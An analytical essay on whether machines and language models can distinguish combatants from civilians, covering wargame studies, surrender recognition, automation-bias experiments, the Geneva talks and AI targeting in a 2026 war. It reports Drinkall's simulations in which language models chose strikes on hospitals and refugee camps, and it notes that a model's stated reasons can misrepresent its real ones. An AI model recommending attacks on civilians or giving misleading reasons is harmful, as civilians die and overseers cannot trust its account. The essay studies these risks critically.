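Ray Ramos draws a different lesson from his own mistake. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan, and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

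He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He still wants people to make such decisions, because he believes that close combat among civilians requires judgement and that computers only calculate. He would have welcomed a system that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, and he thinks it might have changed the outcome.

Ramos's case supports that kind of help more than it supports his claim that machines can never replace human judgement in ground combat. He was exhausted, in danger and had several reports that seemed to agree, and these are the conditions in which Arkin expects a machine to have an advantage. But Ramos had to decide whether anyone at that location was an enemy, and his experience does not show that a machine would have known.

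Pointing out contradictions also works only if the information reaches someone who will act on it. In Uruzgan, the screeners reported that children were present, but the crew disputed this. The screeners also wrote that the vehicles were leaving, and the crew did not pass that on.

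## Could a reasoning machine supply the context?

In Uruzgan, the information that might have stopped the strike was spread across text messages, maps and conversations, and nobody had all of it. A program could in principle read everything at once. The most likely candidate is a language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions. In a reasoning system, the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. A vision-language model also accepts images. A system that does both could take in the drone's video, a map, the patrol's log and the legal guidance, and write an argument about whether the man in the alleyway is a fighter.

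Scharre allows that reasoning systems might reach such judgements, but he would be cautious about using them. His caution could reflect a permanent limit on machines or only the present state of the technology. In 2020, the legal scholar Elliot Winter divided the work of distinction into observation, recognition and judgement. In the alleyway, observation means detecting the shape of a person with a long object, recognition means classing the object as a rifle, and judgement means deciding whether the person is a lawful target. The dispute is mostly about judgement. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, cites Winter in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* for the claim that machines can already tell whether clothing matches an enemy uniform.

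The case against machines combines five claims, and different critics rely on different ones:

1. Whether soldiers may attack someone depends on facts outside the image.
2. A machine learns reliably only where people can establish the right answers, and for intent they rarely can.
3. The law uses terms such as "direct" that need interpretation.
4. Enemies adapt to whatever the machine looks for, and imitate civilians.
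5. A person must answer for the decision to kill.

Some critics accept that a future machine could overcome the technical difficulties. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) doubts that robots will soon be able to recognise surrender. But he sees no reason in principle why they couldn't eventually, because he thinks a sophisticated enough machine could recognise whatever people can.

### Facts outside the image

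Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, told a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons that situational awareness was a necessary condition for lawful autonomy. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre gave an example of what such awareness can involve. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when warning satellites detected sunlight glinting off clouds and the system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov knew that the satellites were new and that new equipment often failed. He also thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the early-warning radar crews, who saw nothing. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, though he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

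None of this was in the satellite data, and Scharre doubts that an automated system would have flagged its own alarm as suspect. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that today's language models contain a good deal of information about how nuclear strikes would probably unfold, and might reason as Petrov did. Scharre answered, "They might, maybe," and said the question was how reliably they would do so.

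Rodriguez's objection is strong, because a machine may still be able to get facts that are outside the image. On the ridge in Afghanistan, Scharre relaxed when the man with the goats began to sing. A language model given the words "he is singing" could also infer that a scout would be unlikely to sing his report. But it would need a microphone close enough to pick up the song, or a soldier to type the words.

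Much local knowledge never reaches a computer. A patrol may know which families are feuding, or that the men of one village take turns guarding a pump, without anyone having written it down. People at a distance lack this knowledge too, so this is a weakness of remote judgement in general.

A system that does receive many sources still has to work out how they are related. In the district where 2% of the men were fighters, seeing a man with a rifle tripled the odds that he was one. Suppose three reports also name him as a fighter, and each report is five times as likely if he is one as if he is not. If the reports are independent, the chance that he is a fighter rises to about 88%. If all three come from the same informant, they count as one report, and the chance is about 23%. A program could trace the reports to their sources faster than an analyst could, if whoever filed them recorded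 where they came from.

### Answers that nobody can check

The shortage of right answers makes a machine hard to train and hard to test. Language models reduce the training problem. SKYNET's program could learn what a courier was only from phones that analysts had labelled. A language model starts with general knowledge from histories, manuals and news reports, so it could suggest that two men digging beside a road are clearing a ditch even if nobody had given it a labelled example of ditch-clearing.

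Testing is as hard as before, because nobody knows how often such suggestions are right. Official inquiries provide some cases with known answers, but most of these cases are mistaken strikes, and a model that always answered "civilian" would score almost perfectly on them. Developers may also have trained the model on the inquiries' findings, in which case it could repeat the answers without working them out.

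Defenders of these systems can fairly point out that people lack the answers too. A commander who replaced soldiers with machines, or the reverse, would therefore not know whether the change had made mistakes more or less common.

Some engineers get round the shortage by defining intent with a rule and using that rule to produce the answers. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj did this for aircraft in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (July 2026). They simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each of eight types, including bombers, airliners, fighters and missiles. For every second of flight, their program classified the aircraft as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious towards the pilot's own aircraft.

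The program first estimated the type of aircraft from its speed, acceleration, altitude, turning and radar reflection. It then measured how much of the second the aircraft spent getting closer, pointing at the pilot's aircraft and, if behind it, flying in roughly the same direction. From these inputs, it labelled the aircraft's intent correctly 93% of the time.

The researchers had used the same rules to produce those labels. A fighter that met the rules for attacking counted as hostile, and an airliner that met them counted as suspicious. The 93% therefore measures how well the program reproduced their definition of intent. An airliner that turned towards the pilot to avoid a storm would still count as suspicious. The test can't show how well the definition matches what pilots intend.

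The program identified the type of aircraft correctly 88% of the time. Bombers and airliners were hard to tell apart because the simulation gave them similar speeds and radar reflections, so the researchers let the program answer "bomber or airliner". That is sensible when the evidence is unclear, but when the researchers scored whole flights, they counted that answer as correct for either type, even though a pilot deciding whether to fire would need to know which it was.

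The program also had to decide how much weight to give to earlier seconds. A standard formula, Dempster's rule, combines two pieces of evidence like this:

combined belief in X = (sum of the products that agree on X) ÷ (1 − K)

Each product multiplies a belief from one piece of evidence by a belief from the other, and K is the sum of the products whose two beliefs contradict each other. Suppose each second of attacking flight gives 90% belief to "hostile" and leaves 10% undecided. After five such seconds, belief in "hostile" is 99.999%. If the aircraft then turns away and the next second gives 90% belief to "non-hostile", the formula lowers belief in "hostile" only to about 99.99%.

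The Predator crew in Uruzgan made a similar mistake when they kept treating the convoy as a threat after it turned away from Khod. To avoid this kind of mistake, Bhutia and colleagues made their program discard its earlier estimate whenever new evidence conflicted with it strongly enough. This raised accuracy from 85% with the standard formula to 93%.

But a program with no memory, which judged each second separately, also scored 93%. Memory could hardly help, because each label depended only on the type of aircraft and what it was doing in that second. The person with the shovel, by contrast, may look like any farmer a minute after planting the bomb, so the evidence that matters is his earlier conduct. A program that discarded this evidence because he now seemed harmless would lose the context that Scharre had in mind. The researchers also say that their method handles only one aircraft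 at a time and doesn't model deception.

### Reading the law and obeying it

Sharkey's objection that programmers can't translate "civilian" into code is weaker now that language models can work with the words themselves. A developer could give a model both Melzer's guidance and a description of a man burying rifles for unspecified future use. The model could compare the description with the guidance's three tests and answer that the man is making general preparations and keeps his protection.

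But the description already contains the fact that is hardest to establish. From the air, one can see only a man putting a long bundle into a hole. Skill in interpreting the law doesn't reveal what is in the bundle or what he plans to do with it.

Experts often disagree where the law is unclear, as they do about the man who assembles bombs in a workshop. A model can't find an agreed answer when there isn't one, so someone has to tell it which interpretation to apply. Soldiers have the same problem and get their interpretation from their own army.

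Scharre sees a related advantage in people. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and they will do their best to follow that instruction even though nobody has defined it precisely. Scharre is not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he says they might.

*Double Elevation* objects on principle, arguing for a law of war that includes subjectivity, emotion and imagination, and that nobody could reduce to an algorithm. The argument concerns how people ought to make such judgements, not whether a machine would make more mistakes. A machine without emotions might still give the same answer as a conscientious soldier. Anyone who objects to the machine even then is objecting to who decides, which is a matter of responsibility.

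A model that can state a rule may still recommend breaking it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this with three language models whose developers have contracts with the US Department of Defense. In each simulation, one model played six fictional nations in a 14-turn crisis in the air. On every turn, the model wrote down each nation's reasoning and chose up to three actions for it from a list of 30. Another program summarised the results for the next turn. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as railway stations, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

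Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. He counted any strike on a civilian target as a breach of the principle of distinction. The last column of the table shows the total number of civilian strikes divided by the number of simulations that contained at least one.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Civilian strikes per simulation that had any |
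|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | about 5 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | about 4.5 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | about 5 |

The models differed greatly in how often their simulations included any strike on a civilian target. Simulations with at least one such strike had four or five on average, whichever model was playing. One nation's strike may have provoked others, since all six nations could see it. The region made no significant difference to the number of strikes on civilian targets.

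Drinkall also gave every strike on a civilian or mixed-use target a score for expected civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The models had more information about the crisis by then, but they may have chosen more harmful strikes because the simulated war had become more violent. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the additional information made their choices worse.

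The rates depend heavily on the game's design. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression. No soldiers played the same game, so we don't know whether people would have done better. Newer models have since replaced the three that were tested.

The simulation also removed the difficulty in the alleyway, because the list of actions named the hospital as a hospital and the models never had to work out what a target was. The test measured whether they avoided targets they had been told were civilian. A model could pass it perfectly and still mistake a farmer for a bomber if it believed false information that someone had sincerely given about him. Drinkall contrasts his approach with a benchmark by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models openly unlawful orders and measured how often they refused. In that test, too, the models were told the unlawful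 part in advance.

Neither Drinkall's simulations nor the aircraft study used photographs or video, so they don't show how well a vision-language model would judge a person's status. A useful test would have to include people who look alike but differ in status, such as a guard and a fighter with the same rifle. If the test contained only soldiers in uniform and civilians in ordinary clothes, a model could score well just by recognising uniforms. The model would also need to be able to answer that it couldn't tell.

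A legal judgement normally comes with reasons that others can examine. A language model can write such reasons fluently, but Scharre warns that a system's account of its answer may not reflect how the network reached it. The model might write that a man is a fighter because he circled the checkpoint twice, when his age and clothing had more influence on the answer. Testers can check for this by changing one detail of the description at a time. If the answer stays the same without the two circuits but reverses when the man's clothing is changed, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

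### Surrender, real and feigned

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, assumed in his article on surrender that machines could already pick out enemy forces in some settings. He suggested that a robot might find enemy soldiers by looking for any body-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This is the Mumbai network's rule with better sensors, and it would work only where everyone with a gun was an enemy soldier.

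Sparrow gave two reasons to think that surrender would be harder to recognise. One was that a robot would have to see that soldiers had dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up. In 2015 he thought that even the best systems could not reliably recognise objects from a moving machine in natural light.

The other reason was that the signals vary between countries and types of military unit, so a robot would have to recognise the intentions behind them. In Sparrow's account, a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and accept the enemy's control, to signal this, and to make the signal so clear that it would be negligent to miss it. People have evolved to read one another's intentions, and he thought it would be extremely hard for a machine to come close to matching that ability.

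Wood replies that the law requires only a clear signal of surrender, so attackers don't have to judge what the person is thinking. The usual signals, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands, also make it harder for the person to fight. Wood says that machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and that some autonomous platforms already do. Sparrow's third intention partly supports this reply, because a signal that no reasonable soldier could miss should also be among the easier ones for a machine to recognise.

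The technology has improved since Sparrow wrote. A program could use a pose network like the one in Aljawaheri and colleagues' experiments to check whether both hands were above the shoulders and stayed there, and a weapon detector to check whether they were empty. Together they could follow the person for several seconds. Small figures and views from overhead would still cause errors. A wounded man may be able to lift only one arm, and a man who shouts that he surrenders may be too far away for a drone's microphone to pick up.

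How reliable the machine has to be depends on the standard it is compared with. Sparrow describes three: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near-perfection. Suppose soldiers in the field recognise 80% of surrenders, careful soldiers would recognise 95%, and a machine recognises 90%. Someone who wants to minimise wrongful deaths would use the machine, but someone who thinks every surrendering soldier has a right to a careful effort would reject it, because sending a machine doesn't reduce what the attacker owes that soldier. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* also objects to treating reliability as a simple measure. A machine that recognised 90% of surrenders overall might recognise almost all raised hands and hardly any white flags.

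False surrenders cause more trouble. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a war crime called perfidy, and soldiers may sometimes fire on people who appear to surrender if they have good reason to suspect a trick. Sparrow accepts that a machine could recognise the trick if the "surrendering" unit opened fire at once. Deciding what to do if the same unit raised its hands again would be harder. If the machine always held its fire, soldiers could surrender whenever it flew over and go back to fighting when it left. The problem is worse if the drone can't take prisoners because, as Sparrow notes, soldiers who surrendered to it in good faith might be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time if nobody came to collect them.

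People also fall for such tricks, and they can't tell an idle fighter in civilian clothes from a farmer by looking. Wood accepts that machines will usually fail at this too. He proposes that machines treat each person as a civilian until that person takes a direct part in hostilities, for example by aiming a weapon at friendly soldiers or protected people. Waiting this long could endanger any soldiers nearby.

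This rule replaces much of the judgement about a person's status with recognition of an act, which machines can do better. It would have protected the farmers at the ditch in Paktika and the girl with the goats. But Wood acknowledges that acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by phone and planting a bomb can all count as direct participation and are hard to detect, so a cautious machine would miss many people who do these things.

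The rule can also give the wrong answer when someone aims a weapon. A bandit is normally a civilian, so a villager who points his rifle at one is aiming at someone the law protects from attack. Under Wood's rule, the villager might look like a participant in the war, although he fails Melzer's test of belligerent nexus. To judge him correctly, the machine would have to know who the other man was and why he had come.

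Fighters who adapt their behaviour may also cause more trouble for drones than for a platoon. A way of carrying rifles that deceives one drone will probably deceive every drone with the same software until the developers change it, whereas a second soldier may notice what the first missed. If someone discovered the mistake, an update could correct all the drones at once.

### Who answers for the decision?

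Wood puts responsibility on the person who deploys the weapon, and his argument would still apply if a machine could judge perfectly. The law requires attackers, not their bombs or rifles, to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Wood argues that an autonomous weapon doesn't act in the legal sense either, but carries out a process that someone has started.

Wood's main example is similar to the rifle and the rake. An enemy command centre in a city contains mostly soldiers, along with five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries. The centre is important enough that the attacker could lawfully accept up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone would identify the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them, but it would also kill three to five civilians because it mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues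 that the attacker may use the drone, and that choosing the bomb would break the law because the drone would kill fewer civilians.

Some people will object that the bomb kills a cleaner because she is near the target, whereas the drone selects her as a target. Wood answers that the attacker aims to destroy the command centre in both cases, and that the drone has no aims of its own.

Even if he is right, his conclusion doesn't apply to the alleyway. The command centre is a lawful target before anyone launches the drone, and the attacker can weigh the expected mistakes against the value of destroying it. In the alleyway, the only possible target is the man himself, so if the machine is wrong about him, the attack has no military value to weigh against his death.

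Wood's defence also depends on the attacker being able to predict roughly what the weapon will do. This is possible for telling a mop from a rifle, because testers can count the mistakes. Nobody has an error rate for judging a person's status, because there are no right answers to test against, and this makes responsibility harder too. A commander can accept blame for any outcome, but he can't reasonably estimate the risk if nobody knows how often the system is wrong.

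The time between launch and impact also matters. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which have little opportunity to operate independently during that time, from those on a "long leash". Someone firing a weapon on a tight leash can check for signs of surrender just before launch, but someone who sends out a drone to search for hours can't know who it will find or what they will be doing.

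*Robots and respect*, a later article by Sparrow, argues that killing people with autonomous weapons may fail to respect their humanity, even if the weapons make no errors. The strongest form of this argument requires us to regard the robot itself as the killer. Sparrow concedes that if the robot is only a means by which a commander kills, the argument depends on conventions about what counts as respectful. Those conventions can change, so this version would not rule out such weapons permanently.

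Scharre also wants people to keep some decisions because they understand the moral stakes. Petrov knew that a mistake would kill a great many people. Developers could penalise a program heavily for false alarms, which might lead it to the same cautious answer. They would have to choose the size of the penalty, and would then share responsibility for any resulting mistakes.

### Asking for the innocent explanation

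Scharre suggests a use for such systems that avoids some of these problems. An AI system could make the case that the alarm is false instead of estimating the probability of a nuclear attack. It might list possible causes for the officers to check, such as a training tape, a research rocket or a faulty sensor.

A system watching the alleyway could do the same. If it detected a rifle, it could suggest checking whether the man had a permit, whether the village had posted guards after a robbery, and whether a friendly patrol was due. In Uruzgan, it could have flagged that people who stop at dawn may be praying and that a convoy driving away is weak evidence of an attack. Nobody would need to know how accurately the system judged status, because it would only suggest things to check.

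Such a system would produce an innocent explanation whether or not the man was innocent. If its explanations were equally plausible for fighters and farmers, they would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. Any new evidence would have to come from the checks, such as calling the village elder or looking again from a different angle, and someone would need the time and willingness to do them.

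## Does a human decision at the end keep judgment human?

Scharre would have a machine suggest reasons to doubt an alarm. Armed forces more often use machines to find and propose targets, which a person then approves or rejects. Officials say this keeps the decision human, but that depends on what the person can see, how much time they have, and how willing they are to disagree with the machine. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias".

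### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported in May 2026 that this version was still in effect and that it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. The Pentagon had not released a revised version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and none seems to have appeared since.

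The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can also exercise judgement earlier, by choosing where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what. For the Phalanx gun this may be enough, since very little except a missile flies at a warship that fast. But a commander who sends a weapon over a district to look for people with rifles has not judged any of the people it will find.

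In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to attack, without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the new text, which describes current practice as a human initiating actions and foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An analyst with doubts can prevent an attack by withholding approval if the system waits for it. If the system acts unless someone intervenes, the analyst has to notice a mistake and stop the attack in time.

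A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, which is about the future. According to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the Bloomberg report, the armed forces must also not depend too heavily on AI output without human control under the doctrine.

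The law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for their attacks, but Lyngaas reports that it sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in choosing targets.

### Weapons that attack whatever fits a profile

In a 2019 discussion paper, Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, proposed a more exact way to describe what an autonomous weapon attacks. A person using a rifle or an ordinary bomb decides where and when to apply force, while a person using a landmine or an automatic missile-defence gun decides only what kind of thing to attack. The landmine or gun fires when data from its sensors match conditions that its designers have set, and nobody looks at what triggered it. Article 36 calls these conditions the target profile.

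A profile usually fits more things than its designers intended. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms, so it will kill a child as well as a soldier. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms reacts to fewer things, but both army trucks and school buses will still set it off. Article 36 argues that a commander therefore needs to know everything in the area that fits the profile, including things nobody intends to attack. A weapon that reacts to engine heat might be acceptable in a desert where only enemy armour is moving, but on a road with civilian traffic it could kill many civilians.

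In the alleyway, the profile might be "a person holding a rifle" and the intended targets would be fighters. It would fit all 312 armed men in the invented district, although only 18 are fighters. The commander could narrow the profile by adding conditions such as "after midnight" and "within 200 metres of an army post". It would then fit fewer villagers, but also fewer fighters. Article 36 expects that future profiles might include earlier sensor data or information about the surroundings. These additions might bring the profile closer to the intended targets, but they would make it harder for the commander to work out who else fits.

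Article 36 proposes banning systems that target people, systems that can change their own profile, and systems whose profile the user cannot effectively understand. Users of other systems would have to control where and for how long those systems operate. The ICRC has also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and Hehir notes that a broad coalition of civil society organisations supports that ban.

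A ban on targeting people avoids the need to settle how well machines can judge a person's status. But it would also prohibit weapons that made few mistakes on a front line that civilians have left, where nearly everyone who fits the profile of an armed person may be a soldier. Hehir answers that better recognition would not remove the danger, because governments and terrorists could also use it to hunt particular people or groups.

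The proposed ban applies only to weapons that attack without a person evaluating the target. If the same software puts a red box around a man on a screen and an officer approves the strike, the system no longer counts as an autonomous weapon, even if the officer relies only on the box.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At their review conference in December 2021, they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that they agreed to meet for ten days in 2022 to consider possible measures, and blames mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel for the outcome.

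By 2026 diplomats had a draft framework. In September the United States and Russia forced the removal of a clause that would have required people to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS. The draft still called for human control and judgement in general terms. The deleted clause would have been easier to check because it required a specific step, the review of each target.

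The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not agree to make it binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting formal negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

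The opposition extended beyond those three countries. *Росія не зняла заперечень*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, relays a Guardian report that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Some delegates thought existing law was sufficient. Diplomats accused the Russian delegation of deliberately wasting time, but said the American delegation had looked for a statement everyone could accept. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the two-year mandate a "concrete result" that would help determine which weapons to ban and which to regulate.

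Even a binding treaty might not affect most of the military AI in use. The definition in the UN talks covers only systems that both select a target and strike it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) points out that this excludes software such as Maven, which identifies targets for people to strike. For these systems, the protection against mistakes is the person who approves the target.

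### Looking for camouflaged soldiers

Psychologists have tested how well people supervise machines of this kind. In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues showed 91 college students 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether each slide contained a soldier in camouflage. Some students worked alone, while others had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

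The students could follow the aid when it was wrong, which the researchers call "misuse", or ignore it when it was right ("disuse"). Misuse was more common at all three levels of the aid's accuracy.

A year later the same group found the opposite tendency in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*. Across three experiments with nearly 275 students in total, participants tended to rely on their own answers. They said they expected more of a machine than of a human partner, but they were more likely to disregard the machine's good advice than the partner's. The researchers suggest that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so the first mistakes shock them.

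The two results make it hard to predict what an officer will do with a proposed target. The officer may accept too many of a system's proposals before it makes an obvious mistake, and too few afterwards. Researchers tell people about the mistakes in an experiment, but many mistaken strikes in war are never discovered, as the earlier cases show, so an officer may keep the initial trust for a long time.

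### When "unknown" looks like "enemy"

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid meant to prevent friendly fire. A soldier points a device at someone, and it sends out a signal. If the other person carries a working transponder, the transponder replies and the device reports a friend. If there is no reply, the device reports "unknown", and the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken.

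Twenty-four people did a simulated version of this task with and without the aid. The researchers varied how reliable the aid was, and told only half the participants how reliable it was each time. They measured how readily each person treated a target as hostile. A person should be much more willing to shoot at an "unknown" when nearly all unknowns are enemies than when many are not. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their behaviour more appropriately than those who had to guess.

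People who believed that the aid was reliable tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief in its reliability did not correlate significantly with reliance. Someone can accept that an aid is right four times in five and still use it as though it were always right.

The aid also shows how a machine's output can take on a different meaning by the time someone acts on it. "No transponder replied" is a fact about a radio signal, just as "rifle" is a fact about an object. The soldier has to judge from it whether the person is an enemy, and that judgement depends as much on the proportion of enemies among people without transponders as on the device. In a village full of civilians without transponders, almost every "unknown" is harmless.

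### Reversing a decision to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed participants a quick series of images, each with a symbol that marked the target as an enemy or a civilian. One of the images then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether the target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its own answer, which the researchers had chosen at random so that it would be worthless as advice. Participants could keep or change their first answer, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

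To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. Participants still reversed their answers most of the time when the robot disagreed. They were right about 70% of the time before hearing the robot and about 50% afterwards, which is no better than chance.

The robot's appearance made little difference to how much people trusted it. In the first experiment, people trusted a physical robot no more than the same robot on a screen. In the second, they trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike.

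The experiment shows that a person can make the final decision and contribute almost nothing to it, even though an observer who saw only that step would report that a human had decided to fire every missile. It doesn't prove that people would abandon a judgement for which they had good evidence. The participants had reason to doubt themselves, because they were relying on memory of images they had seen very briefly, and they had no way to find out that the advice was random. A sensible person who is unsure may well defer to a machine that someone has chosen to provide.

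The study also tested memory for symbols instead of judgement about people. The researchers knew who was an "enemy" because they had drawn the symbol. An officer looking at a man with a rifle has no symbol to remember, and is probably even less confident in his first answer.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran the largest of these experiments for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could receive advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less so. They could then change their answers.

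People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how the adviser's competence was described also affected how much people relied on advice.

The participants were members of the public, so the results cannot be used to predict how often trained officers would defer. But the pattern is worrying for an army that introduces a new system quickly, because a short course may take operators from no knowledge to a little, the level at which overreliance was greatest in this experiment.

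### Which remedies helped

Explaining a machine's weaknesses can backfire, because it can make mistakes seem understandable and lead people to trust the machine too much. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), by Dzindolet and colleagues, again used slides of Fort Sill and found that students who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students trusted it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

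Telling people how often the machine is right worked better in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Armies could do this for object recognition, but not yet for judgments about whether a person is a combatant. Nobody has counted how often labels such as "fighter, 92%" are right, so the number misleads an officer who sees it on a screen about how much to rely on the label.

Holding people accountable for their decisions also reduced mistakes in a laboratory study. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had people monitor a computer task with an automated aid. Those whom the researchers held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report, and less often followed the aid when other information contradicted it.

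This supports the Pentagon's insistence that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, at least if someone later checks the decision. An officer whose mistakes stay hidden has little reason to feel accountable. But accountability can't make up for missing evidence. If the participants in Holbrook's experiment had feared punishment, they might have thought harder about which symbol they had seen, but they still couldn't have looked at it again.

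Asking the person to judge before seeing the machine's answer may be useful, but it isn't sufficient. Participants in both 2024 experiments answered first, and many still changed their minds. The method does have the practical advantage of recording how often the machine changed someone's decision, and in which direction. An army couldn't measure this if it showed its officers the machine's proposal first.

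### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The American military used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas. Sources familiar with the operations told him that tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude had searched intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders. Palantir's Maven Smart System collects possible targets and moves them through the steps towards a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people had previously done this in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand.

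Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." This may be accurate on the public evidence, since no report here describes Maven or Claude launching a weapon. But the statement covers only who gives the final approval, not how many proposals people rejected, what they saw before approving one, or which possible targets the software never showed them. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

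Retired general Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, said the command had built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it against Iran. At 1,000 targets a day, there are about 86 seconds for each decision, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

That figure applies only if one person makes every decision, one after another. If ten teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have more than 14 minutes per target. Planners may also have studied some targets for months. An army would have to publish how long its reviewers actually spent on each target. The Israeli officers who described approving Lavender's targets gave such a figure, about 20 seconds.

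Many targets in such a campaign are probably buildings, launchers and radars, so neither figure measures how long anyone spent judging a person's status. The war's best-known error also concerned a place. In February an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. The dispute is about the target data, and Lyngaas reported that it was unclear whether AI had played any role.

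War on the Rocks describes another way software can shape a decision, which it calls a "triage trap". A program that ranks targets also determines which options a commander sees. Suppose it has 500 possible targets and displays the 20 with the highest scores. The commander can reject all 20 but can't choose any of the other 480, or notice a pattern among them that contradicts the reasons for the top 20. Reviewing each proposal carefully would not correct this, because the program has already made the selection.

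### A vehicle near Barisha

An older case shows how a machine's correct detection can lead a person to decide whether someone is a combatant. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019. Most of the surveillance focused on his compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

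The strike killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and had stopped to buy coffee. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander wrongly judged that the people in it were a threat. He might have made the same mistake if a human observer had reported the vehicle, but none had, so without Maven the three men might have driven past. A tool that only finds objects can therefore increase the number of judgements about people, and some of those judgements will be wrong even if the tool identifies every object correctly.

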